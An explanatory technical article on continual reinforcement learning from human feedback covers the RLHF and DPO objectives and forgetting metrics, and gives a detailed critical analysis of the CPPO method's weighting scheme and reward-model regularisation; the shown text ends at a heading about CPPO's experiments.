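# Continual reinforcement learning from human feedback: CPPO, COPR and continual DPO

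## Why can learning new human preferences make a language model lose old ones?

Continual reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on one set of human judgements after another while trying to preserve what it learned from earlier sets. Developers want this because expectations of a chatbot change and products gain new uses and new groups of users, each of which brings new judgements about which answers are good. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, distinguish two cases. In the first, a society's values shift and the model should drop an outdated norm. In the second, a developer adds a value or a group of people whose preferences should sit alongside those the model already has. Forgetting is most clearly harmful in the second case, because the model was meant to keep its old preferences.

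Researchers have proposed several methods for this problem, including continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO), which weights training examples individually, and continual optimal policy regularization (COPR), which uses earlier versions of the model as constraints. Both modify a standard training procedure, and most of the difficulty can be seen in that procedure alone.

### How human rankings train a model

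In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a reward that a designer has written as a formula. Nobody can write such a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its objective on those judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work from 2011 on "preference-based" reinforcement learning. The name RLHF came later, and the method became widely known through its use in language models.

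The model under training goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three stages that became the usual recipe:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.
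2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over 33,000 prompts. The team then trained a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single numerical score.
3. Reinforcement learning. The policy wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

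The reward model lets a limited number of rankings guide training on prompts that no person has judged. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, another advantage is that developers can test the reward model in isolation before any policy depends on it.

Rankings become scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of a pairwise comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

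$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

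The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Two reward models trained on different preference datasets therefore have no common zero, and a score of 2 for a summary may not mean the same thing as a score of 2 for a piece of advice. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

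A policy that simply chased the reward model's score would soon produce text unlike anything the reward model had seen, where the score means little. The third stage therefore includes a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that usually comes from the supervised stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy does. $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses where the reward model is accurate, and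 it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The optimal policy for this objective is $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the reward of one is higher by 1. The optimal policy makes that response about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 7.4 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$.

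In practice developers approach this solution by small steps, and for RLHF the usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It limits the size of each step by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

For a language model, each step $t$ is the choice of one token, a word or piece of a word. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the text. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better than expected the choice turned out, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a token's probability has already risen by half, so that $\rho_t = 1.5$. If its advantage is $+1$, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2,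 the minimum is 1.2, and raising the probability further does not increase the objective. If its advantage is $-1$, the terms are $-1.5$ and $-1.2$, the minimum is $-1.5$, and the objective still pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore limits how much a large change can improve the objective, but not how much it can worsen it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a "trust region", a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy.

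Clipping only limits how far the policy moves from a very recent version of itself, so many small updates can still take it arbitrarily far from where it started. Of the two restraints, only the KL penalty is measured against a fixed reference.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reads the exact solution backwards. If the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward, then the reward is recoverable from the two policies: it equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains works as a score computed from the policy being trained, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid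 x)\big)$. Putting this score into the reward model's loss, and averaging over the $N$ ranked pairs in the dataset, gives a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x_n,\,y_{w,n}) - s_\theta(x_n,\,y_{l,n})\Big).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy currently orders the pair. When training starts from the reference policy, every pair begins with weight 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 when the bracketed difference reaches 2, and it is above 0.5 for a pair in the wrong order. DPO needs only a fixed file of ranked pairs and generates no text during training. New preferences can therefore be added to a finished model by continuing training on another file, but this can make the model lose old ones.

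### What a second dataset does to the first

*COPR* (2024) sets the problem out formally. Preference datasets $\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2, \ldots$ arrive one at a time, each with its own hidden reward function $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ that describes what the people behind it wanted. The starting policy $\pi_0$ is the supervised model. Training on $\mathcal{D}_t$ begins from the weights of $\pi_{t-1}$ and produces $\pi_t$. The aim after $t$ datasets is a policy that earns high reward on all of them, for instance a high value of

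$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_i(x,y)\big],$$

although in general the developer no longer has the full datasets $\mathcal{D}_1$ to $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of sequence. In a task-incremental sequence, the task changes, for example from answering questions to summarising posts to finishing film reviews. In a domain-incremental sequence, the task stays the same but the subject matter changes, as when a model learns which cooking advice people prefer and then which legal advice they prefer. Wu and colleagues define both terms for instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions paired with answers, and the definitions apply unchanged to preferences.

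The KL penalty only partly protects the earlier preferences. In stage $t$ the natural reference policy is $\pi_{t-1}$, which already contains everything the model has learned, and the penalty discourages departure from it. But the penalty is an average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}_t$, so it restrains the policy only on the new prompts. The same weights also produce the responses to the old prompts, and those can drift without adding anything to the loss. Even on the new prompts, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty in stage $t+1$ then measures departure from $\pi_t$, so the small departures that each stage permits can add up. A reward model retrained only on new comparisons can lose old preferences in the same way, since no term in its loss depends on the old comparisons.

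The loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured it for DPO in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model from Meta, in two stages, with up to 9,000 ranked pairs in each. One stage used pairs that crowdworkers had judged for helpfulness and the other used pairs judged for harmlessness, both from the public HH-RLHF dataset. Their accuracy score is the share of test pairs on which training increased the model's leaning towards the preferred response, compared with the original model, so 50% means no net change. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.1% after the helpfulness stage and 55.4% after the harmlessness stage that followed, a loss of about two thirds of the gain. In the opposite order, harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, a loss of about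 one third. When helpfulness came first, the largest losses were on the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

Other pairings of objectives gave different results. When a model trained on instruction following was then trained on honesty, with both objectives drawn from another dataset, its instruction-following score rose from 85.1% to 87.8%. Training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%, so the two objectives evidently reward much the same behaviour. Whether training on a second dataset erodes what the model learned from the first depends a good deal on which behaviours the two reward.

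Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that models lose old preferences because the new data pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the old data. Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, and no pair had its label reversed. They also compared the direction in which the second-stage data pushed the weights with the direction in which the first-stage data would have pushed them. The average cosine between the two was between $-0.007$ and $+0.028$ in every run, where $-1$ would mean exact opposition. They suggest that drift, unequal strength of the two signals, or lack of exposure to the old data is a more likely cause.

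That last suggestion fits the argument about prompts above, but the evidence for it is limited. The measurement was taken only five to eight times per run, against one small fixed batch of old data, and it covers only the roughly 1% of parameters that this form of training changes. A slight opposition at each step could also add up over the roughly 281 steps of a stage. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

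Any remedy for forgetting has to balance what the continual learning literature calls stability, the retention of old behaviour, against plasticity, the capacity to acquire new behaviour. Freezing the weights gives perfect stability but prevents learning, while training freely on $\mathcal{D}_t$ lets the model learn the new data well but does nothing to protect old behaviour. In RLHF the coefficient $\beta$ adjusts this balance only crudely, because it restrains the changes the developer wants along with those that nobody asked for.

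### The standard remedies

Continual learning is older than language models, and most of its remedies transfer.

**Parameter regularisation** adds a penalty for moving the weights. The simplest version penalises the squared distance between each weight and its value after the previous task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives a larger penalty to changes in the weights that mattered most to the old tasks. It estimates each weight's importance using Fisher information. Neither version needs the old data during later training, but both are limited because distance between weights is only a rough guide to change in behaviour.

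**Distillation from the old model** penalises changes in outputs. In learning without forgetting (LwF), the developer records the old model's responses to the new examples before training, then penalises the model for departing from them. The KL penalty in sequential RLHF is similar. Both may fail to protect old behaviour that the new prompts don't elicit.

**Experience replay** keeps a sample of each old dataset and mixes it into later training, so that old prompts appear in the loss. The sample can be small. The 2023 version of *COPR* stored 1% of the data from past tasks, and the 2024 version used 5% by default. But with a small sample, the model sees the same few examples repeatedly and may memorise them without keeping the general preference behind them. Some methods combine replay with distillation. DER++, for example, stores the old model's output scores with each saved example.

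Wu and colleagues list another family of methods that gives each new task its own parameters, such as a small adapter. This protects the old parameters, but the model grows or needs a way to select which adapter to use.

Full retraining, called Iterated RLHF, avoids the problem by continuing to train on the old data. Whenever new preference data arrive, the developer combines them with everything collected so far and retrains the reward model and the policy on the mixture. *COPR* takes the procedure from Bai and colleagues' 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and Ouyang and colleagues had likewise noted that reward modelling and reinforcement learning can alternate indefinitely as new comparisons come in. If ten datasets of equal size arrive one by one and each retraining passes once over all the data so far, the total is 55 dataset passes, against 10 for a purely sequential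 method. The developer must also keep every past dataset, which privacy commitments or licences may not allow. For these reasons, researchers usually use Iterated RLHF as an upper bound against which they compare less demanding methods.

### Keeping score

Experiments in this area share a handful of metrics. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In older work the score was classification accuracy. For preferences it is typically the rating that a separate scoring model gives to the policy's responses. The 2024 version of *COPR* defines four quantities:

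- The average score after task $k$ is $\mathrm{AA}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$, the mean over all tasks so far.
- The average incremental score is $\mathrm{AIA}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{AA}_i$, the mean of the average scores at every stage, so that it reflects the whole history as well as the end point.
- Backward transfer, $\mathrm{BWT}_k$, is the mean of the differences $a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}$ over the earlier tasks $j = 1, \ldots, k-1$, in other words the average change on those tasks since the model finished training on each. A negative value means forgetting.
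- The forgetting measure is $\mathrm{FM}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(\max_{i<k} a_{i,j} - a_{k,j}\big)$, the average drop from each earlier task's best past score.

Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on task 1 after training on it. After training on task 2 it scores 0.74 on task 1 and 0.70 on task 2. Backward transfer is $0.74 - 0.80 = -0.06$, and the forgetting measure is 0.06. The average score is $(0.74 + 0.70)/2 = 0.72$, and the average incremental score is $(0.80 + 0.72)/2 = 0.76$.

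With two tasks, the forgetting measure is always backward transfer with its sign reversed, but the two can differ in longer sequences. If task 2 had raised the score on task 1 to 0.84 and task 3 had then lowered it to 0.74, task 1 would contribute $-0.06$ to backward transfer and 0.10 to the forgetting measure.

Backward transfer can also make a method that learns little look good. A policy that reaches only 0.70 on task 1 and stays there has a backward transfer of zero, which is better than the example policy's $-0.06$, even though it scores lower on task 1 at every point. Backward transfer is therefore informative only alongside the scores the policy had right after learning each task.

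## How does CPPO decide what to learn and what to keep?

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF restrains every response with the same strength, whether or not the policy's old behaviour is worth keeping. CPPO, a modification of PPO introduced by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), varies the restraint by response. (Lin, Lin and colleagues' *CPPO* (2025) is an unrelated method for faster reasoning training.) Zhang and colleagues' method starts from the idea that a good policy gives high probability to responses that earn high reward. It therefore uses each response's probability and reward together to determine whether the policy should change or keep its behaviour.

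### The ideal objective

Suppose a policy $\pi_{t-1}$ has finished task $t-1$ and now faces task $t$, which brings new prompts $\mathcal{S}_t$ and new human rankings. Write $\hat r_t$ for the reward model after training on those rankings, to keep it apart from the hidden reward $r_t$ that it tries to capture. The usual objective in continual reinforcement learning adds up the new reward and subtracts a KL penalty on the old prompts:

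$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}_t,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_t(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}_{t-1}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues narrow both terms. A language model chooses from a huge vocabulary, and the usual ways of generating text favour probable responses, so they argue that training should concentrate on the rewards of responses the policy is likely to give. As for retention, they want the new policy to keep the old behaviour that earned high rewards and see no reason to keep the rest. The objective becomes

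$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_1}\big[\hat r_t(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The learning set $D_1$ contains responses that the current policy gives to new prompts and whose probability is more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. The retention set $D_2$ contains responses that the old policy gave to old prompts and whose reward is more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean.

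Strictly, the old reward model $\hat r_{t-1}$ should be used to judge which old responses were good. Zhang and colleagues use $\hat r_t$ instead, assuming that the two models give about the same scores on old prompts. Whether this holds depends on how they train the reward model, described below.

### A cheaper penalty

Computing a KL divergence requires the old policy's probability for every entry in the vocabulary at every token. In one round of summarisation training, the model writes 512 summaries of up to 50 tokens, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. Zhang and colleagues report that storing these probabilities takes 1.28 GB. Their figures multiply out to 2.56 GB, but the reported total leaves out the factor of two bytes per number.

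They replace the KL divergence with a squared difference of log-probabilities, computed only for the token that actually appears in the response:

$$L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i(\theta) = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big)^2.$$

KR stands for knowledge retention, and $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The policy now needs one stored number per token, about 50 kilobytes for the whole round. The paper gives half that because of the same error, but with either figure this reduces storage by a factor of 50,000.

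Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.20 and the new one gives it 0.30. The log-probabilities differ by about 0.41, and the penalty is the square of that difference, about 0.16. While the two policies stay close, the average of this square over tokens sampled from the old policy is about twice the KL divergence, which makes it a reasonable substitute. However, that relation holds only if every token has equal weight, and CPPO weights tokens unequally.

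The squared penalty is also the same in both directions. If the token's probability had dropped to 0.13, the penalty would still be 0.16. So for a response worth keeping, the penalty discourages making it more likely as much as making it less likely.

### From two sets to two weights

The remaining steps follow PPO, replacing the raw reward with the advantage and clipping the probability ratio to limit each update. At this point, each response either counts in a term or doesn't, depending on which of the sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ it belongs to.

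Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical because too few responses would pass the thresholds. They cite Cantelli's inequality, by which fewer than $1/(1+k^2)$ of any set of values can lie more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. With their own setting of $k = 0.85$ that bound is 58%, which hardly establishes scarcity. For values on a bell curve the true share would be about 20%, still enough to discard most of each batch. They therefore give every response two positive weights, $\alpha$ for learning and $\beta$ for retention:

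$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\alpha(x,y)\,L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i(\theta) - \beta(x,y)\,L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i(\theta) - c\,L^{\mathrm{VF}}_i(\theta)\Big].$$

$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is PPO's clipped objective, $L^{\mathrm{VF}}$ is the error of the critic, and $c$ is a constant. The critic is a network that predicts future reward, and its predictions are used to compute the advantages. The weight $\beta(x,y)$ is unrelated to the coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ everywhere gives plain PPO.

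The published settings include two coefficients that don't appear in this objective. One is a "reg-coef" of 0.1, which presumably scales the whole retention term. The other is a KL penalty coefficient that starts at 0.1. It is among the default settings of the software library the team used, so the ordinary KL penalty may have stayed on alongside the new retention term.

How the two weights interact is easiest to see in the first round of a task, when the responses come from $\pi_{t-1}$ itself. The ratio $\rho$ in the clipped objective is then the same ratio that appears in the penalty, and $L^{\mathrm{KR}} = (\log\rho)^2$. Imagine that each token's probability could move independently of all the others. A token with advantage $A$ would gain roughly $\alpha A\log\rho$ from moving and pay $\beta(\log\rho)^2$, so it would settle near

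$$\log\rho \approx \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{A}{2},$$

unless clipping stopped it earlier. The advantage sets the direction of the change, and the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ sets its size.

### Five types of response

CPPO chooses the weights by grouping the responses in each batch by probability and reward. A value counts as high if it is at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean, and low if it is at least $k$ below.

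| Type | Probability | Reward | Learning weight $\alpha$ | Retention weight $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | high | high | raise | raise |
| Overfitting | high | low | raise | lower |
| High-variance | low | high | raise | lower |
| Noisy | low | low | lower | lower |
| Normal | at least one of the two in the middle range | | 1 | 1 |

CPPO strengthens both learning and retention for high-performance responses, because they are already what the developer wants. An overfitting response is one that the policy favours although it scores badly. Its advantage is usually negative, so a larger $\alpha$ reduces its probability more, while a smaller $\beta$ weakens the retention penalty that would keep it likely. A high-variance response is a good one that the policy seldom produces, so CPPO lowers $\beta$ because retention would keep it rare. For noisy responses, which are both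 unlikely and poor, CPPO lowers both weights, because Zhang and colleagues worry that learning from them leads the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

Most responses are normal. If probability and reward followed independent bell curves, about 16% of a batch would fall into the four special types, or about 80 of 512 responses. CPPO would train on the other 84% using PPO with an unweighted retention penalty. The ideal objective would have excluded many of these responses, so replacing sets with weights changes the method considerably, even though the set version is formally a special case of the weighted one.

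The ideal objective and the table contradict each other on high-variance responses. These responses have low probability, which puts them outside $D_1$, and high reward, which would put them inside $D_2$. Under the ideal objective, the policy would learn nothing from them and preserve their current low probability, but under the table it learns more and preserves less. The table's rule is more sensible, since a good response that the policy rarely gives ought to become more common, but it can't follow from the derivation. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal objective as an intuitive expression of their idea, and the support for the five rules has to come from the experiments.

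### The heuristic weights

The simpler version of CPPO computes the weights from fixed formulas. Let $d_P$ be the number of standard deviations by which a response's probability exceeds the batch mean, and $d_R$ the same for its reward. Both are negative for values below the mean. With $k = 0.85$, an upper bound of 2.5 and a lower bound of 0.5:

- High-performance: $\alpha = \min(2.5,\; d_P/k)$ and $\beta = \min(2.5,\; d_R/k)$.
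- Overfitting: $\alpha = \min(2.5,\; d_P/k)$ and $\beta = \max(0.5,\; 2 + d_R/k)$.
- Noisy: $\alpha = \max(0.5,\; 2 + d_P/k)$ and $\beta = \max(0.5,\; 2 + d_R/k)$.

Each weight equals 1 exactly at the threshold and moves away from 1 in a straight line until it reaches a bound.

If the rewards in a batch have mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0, the middle range for reward is 1.15 to 2.85. A response whose probability is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and whose reward is 3.7 is high-performance, with learning weight $\alpha = 1.5/0.85 = 1.76$ and retention weight $\beta = 1.7/0.85 = 2.0$. If the same response had a reward of 0.7, it would be overfitting. Its learning weight would still be 1.76, but the retention formula would give $2 - 1.3/0.85 = 0.47$, which is raised to the lower bound of 0.5.

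The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.88 for the high-performance response and 3.5 for the overfitting one, so the overfitting response can move four times as far for the same advantage. Both weights are raised for the high-performance response, but the increases nearly cancel out. The net effect is mild consolidation, since the response moves slightly less than a normal one, whose ratio is 1.

The formulas printed for high-variance responses are wrong. They are identical to those for overfitting responses, but a high-variance response has a negative $d_P$ and a positive $d_R$. A response 1.5 standard deviations below the mean probability with a reward of 3.7 would get $\alpha = -1.76$ and $\beta = 4.0$. The negative learning weight reverses the training signal, so the policy would learn to avoid a good response, and the large retention weight would hold the response at its low probability. Both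 values also violate the paper's constraints for this type, $\alpha$ above 1 and $\beta$ below 1, and lie outside the stated bounds.

Changing two signs repairs them:

$$\alpha = \min(2.5,\; -d_P/k), \qquad \beta = \max(0.5,\; 2 - d_R/k).$$

The example response then gets 1.76 and 0.5, and both weights equal 1 at the threshold, as they do for the other types. The most likely explanation is a copying error in the table, because the surrounding text describes the rule correctly. The ICLR paper doesn't specify which formulas the experiments used, so confirming this would require the code, which is probably in the Hanlard/CPPO repository on OpenI, a Chinese code-hosting platform. If the code contains the same error, only the heuristic version is affected, because the learnable version uses the constraints instead of these formulas.

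CPPO's ideal objective defines a "high" reward using the mean and standard deviation over different responses to the same prompt, but its weights appear to use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, which mixes prompts. A reward model trained on rankings has no common zero across prompts, so a response may count as high-reward partly because its prompt tends to get high scores.

Probability raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues define it only as the generation probability of a response. If that means the product of all its token probabilities, short summaries will look probable and long ones improbable. These products also vary enormously, and once their standard deviation exceeds about 1.2 times their mean, the lower threshold falls below zero. No response can then have a low enough probability to count as high-variance or noisy. Averaging over tokens would mostly avoid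 these problems.

### The learnable weights

Zhang and colleagues think fixed formulas adapt too little as training proceeds, so they also offer a version that learns the weights. It has $2N$ parameters for each batch of $N$ responses, one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ per response. A function keeps each weight between 0.5 and 2.5. This version fits the weights by gradient descent, uses them for that batch and then discards them.

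The loss that it minimises adds together the five types' constraints. Number the types 1 to 5 in the order of the table, and let $\alpha_1$ be the learning weight of the high-performance responses, and so on. After collecting terms, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2\big] + \tau\big(2\alpha_5 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 - 2\beta_5 - \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 + \beta_4\big).$$

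The quadratic part pulls every weight towards 1. The part multiplied by $\tau$ (set to 0.1) raises or lowers weights according to type.

This loss contains no measure of reward or forgetting, which enter only earlier, when the thresholds assign each response to a type. The procedure never checks whether a larger $\beta$ reduced forgetting or a larger $\alpha$ improved learning. The weights are "learnable" only in the sense that an optimiser finds values that satisfy the table's rules.

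The minimiser has a closed form. The paper doesn't define $\alpha_1$ for a type with many members, and the natural reading is the group mean. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ responses belong to a type whose weight should rise. Raising one of those weights by a small amount adds $2(\alpha-1)/N$ to the quadratic part per unit and removes $\tau/n$ from the other part. The two balance at

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\tau N}{2n},$$

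and a weight that should fall settles at $1 - \tau N/(2n)$, unless a bound intervenes. With $N = 512$, $\tau = 0.1$ and 20 responses in each special type, a raised weight would be 2.28. A lowered weight would come out at $-0.28$, so the lower bound holds it near 0.5.

The weights of normal responses also change, because $\alpha_5$ and $\beta_5$ appear in the loss with coefficients of $2$ and $-2$. With 432 normal responses in the batch, their learning weight settles at 0.88 and their retention weight at 1.12. The paper also requires each kind of weight to average exactly 1 across the batch before the bounds take effect.

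Under this reading, all members of a type get the same weight, however far beyond the threshold they lie, whereas the heuristic weights grow with distance. The total extra weight is also the same for each raised type, $\tau N/2 = 25.6$, and is divided among its members, so the rarer a type is in a batch, the larger each member's weight. A raised weight reaches the upper bound of 2.5 when the type has 17 or fewer members.

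Other readings of the loss give quite different weights. If $\alpha_1$ stands for a sum over the group while the quadratic part is still an average, every special weight ends up at a bound. If both parts average over the whole batch, a raised weight settles at 1.05, and the learned weights barely differ from 1. Gradient descent might also stop before reaching any of these values.

Learning the weights takes little time. Zhang and colleagues report about 8 seconds per batch with both the small and largest versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. Generating the responses takes about 400 seconds with the small version and 1,600 with the largest, so the overhead falls from about 2% of generation time to 0.5%. CPPO also uses somewhat more memory than PPO because it stores the probabilities and weights, an increase that the team describes as not particularly substantial.

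### A reward model that also has to remember

CPPO's weights depend on reward scores, so the reward model must also be protected against forgetting. Zhang and colleagues keep a single reward model and continue training it on each new set of rankings. To limit forgetting, they use memory aware synapses (MAS), a general method for neural networks that Aljundi and colleagues published in 2018.

After a network finishes a task, MAS estimates how sensitive its output is to each weight. It passes data through the network, takes the squared length of the output, and averages the size of that quantity's gradient with respect to weight $j$. The result, $\Omega_j$, is the weight's importance. Training on the next dataset then minimises

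$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_j \Omega_j\,(\theta_j - \theta^*_j)^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ are the weights at the end of the previous task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same form as EWC's. MAS needs no labels to compute importance, only inputs.

A reward model outputs a single score $r$, and the gradient of $r^2$ is $2r$ times the gradient of $r$. If the team applied MAS to the raw score, responses with scores near zero contributed little to the importance estimates. The weights MAS protects would then depend partly on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary.

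Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that importance-based methods need additional gradient computations or extra stored values for each parameter, which becomes hard to manage when training spreads a large model over many machines. CPPO limits this overhead by applying MAS to the reward model but not to the policy.

The results are encouraging but cover only two tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 as the reward model, first on rankings of summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, then on rankings for posts about other subjects. After the first dataset, the model agreed with people on 74.4% of the relationship test pairs. After the second, it agreed on 72.0% with MAS and 69.7% without. Accuracy on the new subjects was 74.8% with MAS and 75.0% without. MAS therefore roughly halved the forgetting and barely reduced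 accuracy on the new task.

These figures give only partial support to the assumption that $\hat r_{t-1}$ and $\hat r_t$ agree on old prompts. A drop of 2.4 points means that the two models order at least 2.4% of the pairs differently, and the share could be much larger if each model gets some pairs right that the other gets wrong. The assumption also concerns the scores of responses that the policy generates, which accuracy on ranked pairs doesn't test.

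Using $\hat r_t$ also means the newest reward model determines which old behaviors CPPO protects. If the old policy often gives a response that earlier raters liked but $\hat r_t$ scores low, CPPO treats it as overfitting and removes it faster. This matters most when old and new preferences conflict.

### Which prompts the penalty protects

The ideal objective measures retention on old prompts. The algorithm in the paper's appendix does something else. For each task $t$ it runs as follows:

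1. The reward model trains on the new rankings, with MAS.
2. The policy $\pi_{t-1}$ generates responses to the prompts $Q_t$ of the current task.
3. The program records each response's probability under that policy, its reward and its advantages.
4. It computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each response.
5. The new policy takes several gradient steps on the weighted objective, and the loop returns to step 2.

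No step uses $Q_{t-1}$ or any earlier prompts. The learning and retention terms share one batch of responses, all to new prompts. The team had to use new prompts in place of old ones because they assume that the developer can no longer access historical data. This substitution is hard to see in the main text, which starts to use a single symbol for a prompt and response together just after defining the two sets, so the notation no longer shows where the prompts come from.

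(Read literally, step 2 has the previous task's policy generate the responses throughout the task. PPO normally generates them with the latest policy, and the listing may simply be loose about this.)

CPPO therefore has the same weakness as the ordinary KL penalty, even though it weights the responses. After a policy trained on relationship posts is trained on posts about travel and cooking, it keeps its old way of summarising relationship posts only to the extent that the same learned behaviour produces both kinds of summary.

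Luo and colleagues make the point precisely. Let $\eta$ be a policy's expected reward on an old task, $B$ the range of that reward, $H$ the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies, measured on old prompts and on text that the old policy wrote. They prove that

$$\big|\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) - \eta(\pi_{\mathrm{new}})\big| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

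If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and responses run to 50 tokens, a divergence of 0.0004 per token on the old task guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 in reward on that task. The actual loss may be far smaller. A small divergence on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless they are similar enough to the old prompts to stand in for them.

Luo and colleagues also tested a current-task KL penalty on models that reason about images and text, training them on a sequence of tasks that included medical questions and navigation. The penalty didn't reduce forgetting, and it slowed the learning of new tasks. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that judges each response against others to the same prompt, and a uniform penalty, so the result doesn't show how well CPPO's weights would have worked. Their tasks also differed far more than two groups of Reddit posts do, and a penalty on new prompts is most likely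 to protect old behaviour when the tasks are similar.

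## What did the CPPO experiment show?

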